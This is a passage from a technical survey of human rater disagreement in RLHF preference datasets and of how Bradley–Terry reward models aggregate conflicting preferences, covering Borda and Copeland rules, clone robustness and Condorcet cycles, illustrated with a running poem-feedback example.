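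They tried the check over time on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated responses from language models. They found 44 cases where one rater scored identical responses to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four more looked like mistakes in doing the task, such as a middling score for a response that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled attitude.

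These shares describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common each kind is among all ratings. The cases were matched on prompt, response and model, but earlier turns of the conversation may have differed. All 25 non-attitudes came from greetings, thanks and factual questions, and none came from the 18 cases that involved subjective questions, values or tasks such as creative writing. This is partly because the researchers used the type of content to decide the category. Still, the result gives little reason to dismiss a disagreement about a poem as random answers.

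It is also hard to say how often PRISM's raters contradict themselves. In the main text, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings on nearly identical content are inconsistent, or 19.9%. In an appendix, applying the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 pairs gives 54.9%. The paper reports 56.4% for the median rater, which is close to the higher number.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked the effect of wording using data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They picked out three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had classified as equivalent. Of 281 pairs of ratings on these, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 apart. One rater scored two requests for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. But the average scores for those two prompts also differed,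 at 79.6 and 64.7. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output, so some raters may have seen a difference in meaning that the researcher did not.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. This adds little work, since a 5% repeat rate adds 500 ratings to a project with 10,000. The repeats are better placed in different sessions, because the same person may judge differently under different working conditions, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues.

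### Written reasons

A rater who repeats an answer has a stable view, but it could still rest on a mistake, which asking for a reason can reveal. If a rater rejects the blunt comment because "the poem doesn't rhyme, so the criticism is wrong", and the poem does rhyme, the rater has made an error. "Too long" expresses a taste, and "nobody should talk to a beginner like that" expresses a value judgement. A reason can also show that the rater understood the request differently from everyone else.

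*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a systematic version of this test. Four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another for 500 items, and wrote 1,933 explanations. They then checked their own and one another's explanations and rejected those they judged invalid. An average of 1.50 labels per item remained after raters checked their own explanations, and 1.28 after their peers did. So some of the disagreement was error, and some remained after checking. Peers rejected more than the writers did, which could mean they caught more mistakes or were less sympathetic to unusual readings.

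Raters' reasons are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can give reasons for choices they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* secretly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 200 trials, then asked participants to explain their choice. Some gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. Others didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. A written reason is stronger evidence if the rater also gives the same answer on another day.

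### Who the raters are

If raters' backgrounds predict their answers, random slips can't fully explain the disagreement. In the poem example, experienced poets might mostly choose A and beginners mostly B. That would suggest the two groups differ in taste or needs, and would also suggest which users want which response.

People with similar backgrounds can have stable but different tastes, so the reverse does not hold. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included interactions between traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Raters who had experienced more online toxicity tended to give higher harm scores, and more educated raters tended to give lower ones, but these tendencies poorly predict any one person's ratings. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly suggests that label variation may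 depend more on individual differences on particular items than on rater characteristics or items alone.

Measuring individual differences directly is therefore better. With enough ratings from each person, a statistical model can separate the variation due to the item, the rater, and the particular combination of the two. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a case study in which ambiguous items did not account for most of the disagreement. The model showed stable tendencies in individual raters and consistent patterns in which raters agreed with each other. Random errors would not produce those patterns, but a shared misunderstanding could, as with the raters who all took a jaguar for a leopard, so researchers still need to know the raters' reasons.

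### Prompts and instructions with several readings

Some disagreements arise because the prompt is ambiguous. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable database, and the other prints a command line and waits for input. Raters who prefer different responses may have understood the request differently. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if it is about the formation of Malaysia.

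Researchers can test whether an ambiguous prompt caused the disagreement by rewriting it once for each possible reading and asking the raters again. If the split disappears under every version, the original prompt was underspecified. If 45% of the raters still want a warm comment on a poem after its author has asked for "honest criticism of the technique", ambiguity was not the main cause.

The instructions to raters can be ambiguous too. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists unclear guidelines, poorly defined labels and missing context as causes that come from the task's design rather than from ambiguity in the text. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater could be consistent, so repeating questions would not expose the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10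 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, and looking for items on which groups disagree unexpectedly.

Another approach is to let raters accept more than one response. Chua and colleagues had 20 people in Malaysia mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not and explain why, with three people per prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more responses won a majority, so picking one winner discards responses that most raters would accept. Chua and colleagues also see this as a sign that several interpretations coexist, but the raters' overall acceptance rate could account for the figure. They accepted 65% of all the responses they judged, and if every acceptance were an independent event with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more majority-approved responses. The evidence for different interpretations has to come from the written explanations,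 some of which refer to distinct local or cultural considerations.

### Causes of disagreement in two preference datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two general-purpose preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Most of the data comes from real users' requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four raters judged each pair, calling one response slightly or significantly better or declaring a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had only a slight preference or saw a tie. They found that 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverge.

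They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well on the causes (κ = 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
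| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

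Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences cause most disagreements, and that over 75% are influenced by factors such as length, complexity or the interpretation of the prompt. That seems broadly right, but the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs of responses, without asking the raters. If one response is long and the other short, they could attribute a disagreement to length when a rater had simply clicked carelessly. The "errors" in their table are flaws in the responses, which some raters missed or thought less serious than others did. The table has no category for a rater's own slip, so it can't show how common slips are.

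When choosing a target, the mix of causes matters more than the total. Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and it is mostly a matter of taste that a system could settle by asking the user. Disputes about safety and refusals are closer to disputes about values. They are frequent in MultiPref and almost absent from HelpSteer2, so conclusions about the causes of disagreement in one dataset may not apply to another.

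Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models give contested pairs smaller margins than agreed pairs. They trained Bradley–Terry models and recorded the probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher. With majority-vote labels from MultiPref, the average was 0.786 on pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice, 0.798 on diverging pairs, and 0.820 on pairs where each response had a rater who found it significantly better. Those probabilities correspond to score gaps of roughly 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, so the most contested pairs got, if anything, slightly larger margins.

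Majority voting explains part of this, because it gives a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote the same label. But the problem remained when the researchers trained on every rater's label separately. The averages fell to 0.669 on agreed pairs and 0.663 on diverging ones, so the model became less decisive about both and evidently didn't learn to predict from the text which pairs were contested. The gap was larger in HelpSteer2, where the averages were 0.718 on agreed pairs and 0.678 on diverging ones, but it was still small.

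A large reward margin is therefore not evidence that raters agreed. To check whether they did, a developer needs the individual ratings, which many public datasets don't include. Before this work, public preference datasets either had one rater per pair or merged several ratings into one label. The original release of HelpSteer2 also left out the samples with high disagreement.

### The dispute over filtering

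Developers filter out suspected noise in several ways, which would affect the poem example differently. *Omni-Reward* dropped the 15% of its samples on which raters could not reach a consensus. Here, that rule would delete the comparisons of A with B and of A with C, and the reward model would learn only that B beats C. Removing raters who often disagree with the majority would exclude the 45% who prefer B to A, making it look as if everyone wants bluntness. Removing raters who contradict themselves would exclude nobody, since all 100 are consistent.

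The case for filtering by self-consistency is that unstable ratings can shift the result in one direction instead of cancelling out. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm, and computed for each rater and theme

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of the rater's scores on random sets of the same size).

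Raters with above-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the rest. According to the main text, filtering them out flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, the researchers draw samples of five raters and compare the majority labels with those from the full pool. Of the 150 labels, 17 (about 11%) change if only the more consistent half votes, and 11 change if only the less consistent half votes. Together these make 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure may combine them. Samples of five are also small enough for some labels to flip by chance, and separating those flips from the effect of filtering would require a comparison with a random half of the raters.

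A more serious problem is that the measure doesn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt. A rater who scores every privacy request at 20 and every request involving children at 95 will look very consistent. A rater who distinguishes mild from serious requests within each theme will have a ratio near 1 and look inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores a week later. Filtering on this ratio could remove people who judge case by case, and who may well be more permissive for that reason.

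Filtering out inconsistent raters can distort the result when one side of a disagreement fails the consistency check more often. Suppose that in the poem example 10% of the raters who want bluntness fail the check, compared with 30% of the others, perhaps because more of the others are reading in a second language. After filtering, the majority for A grows from 55% to 61%, although nobody's preference has changed. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent, so their filter is less likely to single out a demographic group. It would still disproportionately remove people with a permissive view of harm. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting improves the resulting reward model.

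In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) propose a compromise. Their Bayesian model uses raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data where groups disagreed systematically, it recovered the true labels better than traditional aggregation methods. Its weakness is that someone has to know which background traits matter. If traits explain as little as they do in PluriHarms, a minority whose members share no recorded trait could still look like noise.

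On this evidence, it seems safest to discard individual ratings that fail a clear test, such as a high score for a response that only repeats the prompt, and to keep raters whose answers vary on contested content. Developers can also compare the winning output before and after filtering. If it changes, they should find out which raters were removed before trusting the new one.

### From diagnosis to target

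Most datasets will contain disagreements with several causes, so a diagnosis has to apply to one kind of prompt, or even a single pair of responses, rather than the whole dataset.

| What the tests find | Likely cause | Suitable target |
|---|---|---|
| Raters change their answers once someone points out a mistake | Error | The true label |
| One person's scores for identical content vary widely, with no plausible reason | No preference | None; leave these ratings out |
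| The split disappears when the prompt has only one reading | Underspecified prompt | What this user meant, which the system can ask |
| The split disappears when the rating criteria are clear | Unclear instructions | None yet; fix the criteria and collect new ratings |
| Answers are stable, and the reasons concern length, format or tone | Taste | The user's own preference, or average utility if one response must serve everyone |
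| Answers are stable, and the reasons concern right and wrong or harm to others | Values | The group's welfare, with weights that somebody has chosen openly |

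## Which response a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks first

Training applies a voting rule even if the developer never chooses a target. If data are unlimited and the model can give any score to any response, the Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda rule, ranking responses by their average win rates. In the poem example, this usually puts B first, although 55% of the raters prefer A to B.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda scores

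Take a single prompt. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from one pool, in which response z has share D(z). Let P(y, z) be the win rate of y against z. The Borda score of y is

Borda(y) = Σ over z of D(z) · P(y, z).

Both draws sometimes produce the same response. We count that as a tie, so P(y, y) = 1/2. With unlimited data, training minimises the average logistic loss

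L(r) = −Σ over y, z of D(y) · D(z) · P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

and each reward r(y) is a free number.

The first step uses the fact that at a minimum the derivative of the loss with respect to every reward is zero. The reward r(y) affects the loss both when raters prefer y to some z and when they prefer z to y. Write s for σ(r(y) − r(z)), the model's predicted win rate. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the first kind of judgement contributes −P(y, z) · (1 − s) and the second contributes (1 − P(y, z)) · s. These add up to s − P(y, z), the predicted win rate minus the actual one. The derivative for r(y) is therefore

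D(y) · Σ over z of D(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

Setting this to zero gives

Borda(y) = Σ over z of D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The fitted model therefore gets each response's average win rate exactly right, even if it gets individual win rates wrong.

For the second step, define f(t) = Σ over z of D(z) · σ(t − r(z)). Every term increases with t, so f is strictly increasing. We showed in the first step that Borda(y) = f(r(y)). The same f applies to every response because counting ties lets the sum run over the whole pool each time. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

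Both steps depend on the logistic curve. With most other S-shaped curves, the terms in the first step would have unequal weights and not add up to an average win rate. The second step needs a curve with no flat stretches. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) examines a variant whose curve can be flat in places, so two responses with different rewards can have the same predicted average win rate. The paper recommends ranking by that average instead of by the rewards.

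The proof also assumes that the loss has a minimum, which isn't always true. If the pool contained only B and C, the loss would keep falling as the gap between their rewards grew, because every rater prefers B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on the squared rewards, which guarantees a single minimum. They prove the Borda result for that version, assuming every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared.

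The two-step proof given here appears in the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, who trace the equation in its first step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the equation in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All four assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the win rates. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the result in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to RLHF.

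Siththaranjan and colleagues study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model has no information about income, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less to everyone, including the students who need it.

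### The fitted rewards in the poem example

Suppose raters compare A, B and C equally often. Excluding self-comparisons, the Borda scores are 0.55 for A, (0.45 + 1.00)/2 = 0.725 for B, and (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225 for C. (Counting them as ties moves all three scores toward one half but keeps their order.) With C's reward fixed at 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Model's prediction |
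|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts all three pairwise win rates incorrectly but matches each response's average win rate. For example, A's two predicted win rates add up to 1.10, as do its two actual ones. B has the highest reward, and the model predicts that only 37% of raters would choose A over B. More data would not change this, because the model was already fitted to the exact win rates. B ranks above A in the best fit because every rater prefers B to C, while only a narrow majority prefers A to C.

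The rewards stay the same when the list of candidates changes. If the system later has to choose between A and B alone, it will still choose B, even though A would win a vote between the two.

The response a policy writes most often after training on these rewards may not be the one the reward model ranks first. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the base model by exp(β · r), so the Borda order determines which responses gain most relative to the base model. Suppose the base model writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. With β = 1, the trained policy writes A 59% of the time and B 34%. With β = 3, it writes B 62% of the time and A 38%.

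Stanford's textbook chapter describes a similar result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The chapter states that a response's gain is proportional to its Borda score, but the proof above shows only that the gains and the Borda scores are in the same order. In the example with β = 1, B's gain is 1.7 times A's, while its Borda score is only 1.3 times A's.

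### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

A Borda score is an average over a pool of responses, so it depends on what the pool contains. Let p be C's share of the responses that the developer draws for comparison. Against a draw of A or of B, A's win rate is 0.05 higher than B's, if we count self-comparisons as ties. Against a draw of C, B's win rate is 0.45 higher. B therefore comes first only if

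0.45p > 0.05(1 − p),

that is, if C makes up more than 10% of the draws. The relative shares of A and B make no difference to which of the two comes first, although they do affect the size of the rewards. In the following table the two have equal shares, and C's reward is 0 throughout.

| C's share of the draws | Reward of A | Reward of B | Predicted share preferring A to B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
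| 5% | 1.29 | 1.19 | 52% | A |
| 10% | 1.24 | 1.24 | 50% | tie |
| 33% | 0.99 | 1.52 | 37% | B |
| 60% | 0.69 | 2.04 | 21% | B |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row, but whether the reward model scores A or B higher depends on how often C appears, even though no rater ranks C first.

Developers affect these frequencies without meaning to. Stanford warns that data pipelines may oversample longer or more controversial outputs, and that different groups of raters may judge different pairs. Oversampling long responses would favour B in the poem example, because C is the padded response. Sending contested pairs to more raters, which seems a sensible way to learn about a close vote, would instead favour A. A ranks first if raters compare A with B more than 4.5 times as often as each of the other two pairs.

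### Near-duplicate responses

Adding new wordings of a response also changes the shares. Suppose the pool contains one wording of C and ten wordings of A and B in total, with the same win rates as before and ties between wordings of the same response. If each wording comes up equally often, C's share is 1/11, or about 9%, and A comes first. Adding a second wording of C gives no information about what anyone wants, but it raises C's share to 2/12, or about 17%, and B comes first.

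In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define two conditions that a reward model should meet when a developer adds a response nearly identical to an existing one. The two responses should receive nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all the existing responses should barely change. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit does not meet these conditions.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have many similar alternatives. Their method represents each response as a point in a space with a measure of distance. The weight w(y) is the probability that y is the candidate response nearest to a randomly chosen point in the space. The new loss multiplies each comparison of y with z by w(y) · w(z), and adds a weighted penalty on large rewards. If someone adds a second wording of C, the two wordings split the weight that C had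 alone, and the other weights hardly change. They prove that this version meets both conditions, provided that win rates change smoothly across the space. They also trained neural networks with both losses, and near-duplicates affected the standard version significantly more.

The weighted fit still ranks responses by average win rate, but with the weights w in place of the shares D, so the 10% threshold in the poem example now applies to C's weight. A distance measure that is sensitive to length might give C, the padded version of B, its own region covering 20% of the space, and B would come first. A measure that mostly reflects meaning might give C only 5%, and A would come first.

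Weighting is an improvement because it makes the winner depend less on how often the language model repeats itself. But Halpern and colleagues point out that developers still have to choose the representation, the distance measure and the space. Those choices could be hard to defend to a rater whose favourite lost because of them.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

According to Halpern and colleagues, developers of many prominent systems train on the majority's choice for each pair. This changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win.

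Xiao, Shi and colleagues derive both rules from one lemma in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). If every pair of responses has the same total weight in the loss, divided between the two responses, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by the sum of their shares. When the shares are win rates, this gives the Borda order. When the majority's choice takes the whole weight, responses are ranked by how many others they beat by majority.

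In the poem example, A wins two majority votes, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. The majority label for B over C would be the same after a 51–49 vote, so the fit no longer reflects the raters' unanimous preference for B over C, which had put B ahead. The Copeland rule always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, whereas Borda sometimes does not.

However, the gap between A's reward and the others' no longer shows how large the majority was. A wins all its comparisons, so the loss keeps falling as A's reward rises, and the final gap depends on when training stops or how strongly the developer penalises large rewards.

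Xiao and colleagues use the lemma to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though Borda violates several standard principles of voting. They argue that only one rater usually judges each pair, so every label is already all-or-nothing. Any response that wins all its recorded comparisons then ranks first in the fit.

This argument is weak for contested prompts, because one rater's choice is poor evidence of what the majority wants. Suppose three randomly chosen raters each judge one of the three pairs in the poem example. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30. B wins both of its own with probability 0.45, since it is certain to beat C. In the remaining 25% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and all three rewards are equal. So B comes first more often than A, the majority's choice. A real reward model also shares its parameters across prompts. If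 it is trained on single labels from many similar requests, about 55% of those labels will favour the blunt response over the warm one, and the fit will probably move back toward the Borda ranking.

Xiao and colleagues accept that any agreement with majority rule under these conditions is largely incidental, because it comes from the cost of hiring more raters. They suggest deliberately using majority labels when several raters have judged each pair. Doing so requires many more judgements, especially for close comparisons such as A against B.

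### When the reward model reverses a unanimous preference

An unrestricted fit never reverses a unanimous preference. If every rater prefers y to z, then any rater who prefers z to some third response also prefers y to it, so y has the higher Borda score. This guarantee can fail when the reward model must compute its scores from a limited set of features.

Micha and colleagues prove this for linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features. Linear rewards are a simplified version of a common design in which a pretrained language model turns each response into a list of numbers and a final layer adds them up with learned weights. The following example adapts their construction, using two features and six responses in three similar pairs.

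| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | 2 | 1 |
| P₂ | 1.9 | 1 |
| Q₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Q₂ | 0.9 | 1 |
| R₁ | 0 | 0 |
| R₂ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Suppose 60% of raters give the two features weights of 1 and 4, and so rank the responses P₁, P₂, Q₁, Q₂, R₂, R₁. The other 40% use weights of −1 and 0, and so rank the responses R₂, R₁, Q₂, Q₁, P₂, P₁. Both groups prefer R₂ to R₁, but they disagree about every other pair.

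Fitting a single linear reward to all the comparisons gives weights of about 0.22 and 0.09. R₁ has a reward of 0, and R₂ has a reward of −0.1 × 0.22 + 0.05 × 0.09 ≈ −0.018. The reward model therefore ranks R₁ above R₂, even though every rater prefers R₂.

The model would rank R₂ first only if its weight on feature 2 were more than twice its weight on feature 1. Those weights would fit the other 14 pairs worse, and most of those pairs affect the loss more because their responses differ much more in their features. R₁ and R₂ are so similar that the loss on their comparison is about 0.69 whichever the model ranks first.

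The problem extends beyond the logistic loss. Micha and colleagues prove that a similar example exists for a broad class of convex losses, including most of those in common use. Using majority labels does not solve the problem, because any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can also reverse a unanimous preference. They propose a procedure that first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those a linear reward can still put there.

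In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) investigate whether more flexible rewards or better data would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, they show that the failure extends to richer classes of reward function, so flexibility alone is not enough. They restore the guarantee for linear rewards in an idealised setting, where the feature differences between compared responses all have the same length and point evenly in every direction. This suggests designing the comparison data to approximate this setting, though even coverage is hard to achieve with thousands of features.

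These results show that a reversal can happen, but not how often. The two responses in the example are nearly identical, so choosing the wrong one might do little harm. The linear theorem also does not cover reward models that adjust their features during training, as many do. Developers can check for the problem by testing the reward model on pairs where all raters agree and counting how often it gets them wrong.

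### The case for and against Borda

A developer might also choose Borda deliberately. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with a narrow majority and strong opposition. B fits that description, since nobody ranks it last. Many people would consider that a good reason to choose B if a system has to give everyone the same comments on a poem.

There is also a theoretical argument for Borda. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that a group's ranking of two options should not depend on how people rank any other option. Borda violates this condition, as the effect of C's share shows. Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it excludes information about how strongly people feel. His weaker condition lets the group's ranking also depend on how many options each person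 ranks between the two. Borda is the only rule that satisfies this condition along with several other principles that nearly all voting rules meet.

In the poem example, the minority ranks C between B and A, while the majority ranks nothing between A and B. Borda in effect treats the minority's preference as the stronger one. That could be correct, but the only evidence for it is which responses happen to be in the pool. If we replace C with A⁺, a padded version of the blunt criticism, the majority ranks the responses A, A⁺, B and the minority ranks them B, A, A⁺. The Borda scores, again without self-comparisons, are then 0.775 for A and 0.45 for B, so A wins easily. No rater's preference between A and B has changed, only whether the padded response is a version of A or of B.

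This makes the argument from strength of preference less convincing for reward models than for elections. Voters usually choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model ranks responses sampled from a language model. The argument is contested even for elections, where *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* disputes the objections to majority rule made by Donald Saari, one of Borda's most thorough defenders.

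Raters can also gain under Borda by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. A rater who wants A to win can help by claiming to prefer C to B, which lowers B's score. If slightly more than 35% of all raters (about two thirds of the majority) did this, B's score would fall below 0.55 and A would come first. Paid raters may have little reason to do this, but users giving feedback on a system they rely on might.

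Another objection is that a rule that favours broadly acceptable responses will favour bland ones. Suppose a prompt asks for a joke, and three equally large groups of raters each have a different favourite. A fourth, mild joke is everyone's second choice, and each group is evenly split over which of the remaining two is better. The mild joke wins with a Borda score of 0.67, against 0.44 for each of the others, although it is nobody's favourite.

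The mild joke also beats each of the others by a two-to-one majority, so the Copeland rule would choose it too, and switching to majority labels would not make the system funnier. The mild joke may be a reasonable choice if the two thirds of the audience who prefer it to each alternative would hate that alternative. But their rankings would be the same if they found the alternative only a little less funny, and average utility could then favour one of the distinctive jokes.

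## Conditions under which taking the highest-reward response is sound

Any finite list of responses has at least one with the highest reward, even if the reward model learned from random clicks or only counts words. To claim that the system ought to give that response, we need a link between the reward and something worth having. People tend to read this stronger claim into the statement that "the system outputs the highest-reward response".

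Taking the highest-reward response may be sound if the reward tracks average utility, which it does if raters differ only by a certain kind of noise. It may also be sound if the reward tracks majority support, which requires the majorities to be consistent with one another and training to recover them. A third possible justification is that the reward reflects an aggregation rule the developer has openly adopted.

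### Raters share one ranking and differ by noise

Rater i's utility for response y can be written as an average plus a personal deviation, uᵢ(y) = ū(y) + εᵢ(y). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank responses in order of average utility ū if the deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The proof also requires a technical condition, which ensures that any advantage in average utility raises a response's win rate above one half.

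The proof uses Borda scores, or average win rates, because the rewards rank responses in the same order. Suppose y has a higher average utility than y′. The utilities of y and y′ vary randomly in the same way around their averages, so y beats any third response at least as often as y′ does. Compared directly with y′, y wins more than half the time. Its average win rate is therefore higher, and so is its reward.

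For example, suppose three summaries have average utilities of 7, 6 and 5, and raters' deviations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The best summary beats the middle one 64% of the time and the worst one 76% of the time. The Borda scores are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, so the ranking is correct even though the deviations don't follow the Gumbel distribution from which the Bradley–Terry formula is derived. The deviations could also be harmless differences in taste rather than mistakes, as long as they are equally large for every response and unrelated across responses.

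The 55/45 example violates this premise whatever the raters' utilities are. Under the theorem's assumptions, a win rate depends only on the gap in average utility, and a larger gap can't produce a lower win rate. A majority prefers A to B and every rater prefers B to C, so average utility would have to fall from A to B to C. The gap between A and C would then be larger than the gap between B and C, so A would have to beat C 100% of the time, as B does. But A beats C only 55% of the time. The assumptions fail because whether a rater dislikes harshness affects that rater's comparisons of A with both B and C.

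Developers can also use this reasoning as a check. If a majority of raters prefers response A to B and a majority prefers B to C, then A should beat C by at least the larger of those two majorities, allowing for sampling error. Statisticians call this property strong stochastic transitivity. If well-measured triples of responses violate it, the theorem doesn't apply.

Passing the check is weaker evidence, because comparisons alone can't identify average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an example of two responses. The first is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the second is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In another population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. The comparisons split 50–50 in both populations, so any method that uses only comparisons must give the same answer for both and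 be wrong about one. To claim that a response has the highest average utility, a developer needs some evidence about how much people care, such as ratings on a scale that raters use in a similar way.

The error can be large when deviations differ between responses. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered responses from 0 to 1. Responses below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone. Those from 0.8 upward were worth twice their number to half of the raters and nothing to the other half. A response's average utility equals its number in both ranges, so the response at 1 is the best. The fitted rewards instead closely followed the Borda scores, which are highest, at about 0.90, for responses just below 0.8. The response at 1 has a Borda score of only 0.55.

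### Majorities are consistent with one another

A developer might set aside average utility and require only that the output respect majority preferences. That works only if those preferences form a ranking, and sometimes they don't. For example, on another prompt with responses A, B and C, suppose 40% of raters rank them A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, even though each rater's ranking is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a similar case with three raters, where each of the three majorities is two to one.

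In the 40/35/25 example, for every response there is another that at least 60% of raters prefer. Training still ranks one first. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0.34 for B and 0 for C, so B comes first even though 65% of raters prefer A to B. Any ranking has to contradict at least one of the three majorities, and this one contradicts two. The model also understates each majority by about 17 percentage points. It predicts 48% for A over B, 58% for B over C and 43% for C over A, while the actual shares are 65%, 75% and 60%.

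The pool of comparisons now has even more influence than in the 55/45 example, where C could never win. With the same raters, a developer could make any of the three responses come first by changing the pool. For example, A comes first if the pool is 40% A, 40% B and 20% C, and C comes first if it is 60% A, 10% B and 30% C.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, assuming no exact ties, a reward can capture the raters' preferences if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They count a reward as capturing these preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward. A cycle would require A's reward to exceed B's, B's to exceed C's and C's to exceed A's, which is impossible. Without a cycle, the majority preferences place all the responses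 in a single order, and any rewards that decrease along that order will work.

Checking responses three at a time is enough to detect cycles. Suppose a longer cycle runs from y₁ to y₂ to y₃ and eventually back to y₁. If a majority prefers y₃ to y₁, the first three responses already form a cycle. If not, y₁ beats y₃, and leaving out y₂ gives a shorter cycle. Repeating this step always ends with a cycle of three responses.

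When the task is to pick one response, a cycle among lower-ranked responses doesn't matter. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. No reward can reproduce all of these majorities, but the fourth response is the Condorcet winner, so a developer who cares about majorities has a clear choice.

### How likely cycles are

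Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the list of responses grows. With n responses, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), for positive constants c₁ and c₂. They make the following assumptions:

- Every rater has a strict ranking of all n responses.
- The panel has at least three raters, and its size stays fixed as n grows.
- Raters draw their rankings independently, either with all rankings equally likely or from what Liu and colleagues call the Luce model. In that model each response has a positive weight. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on.
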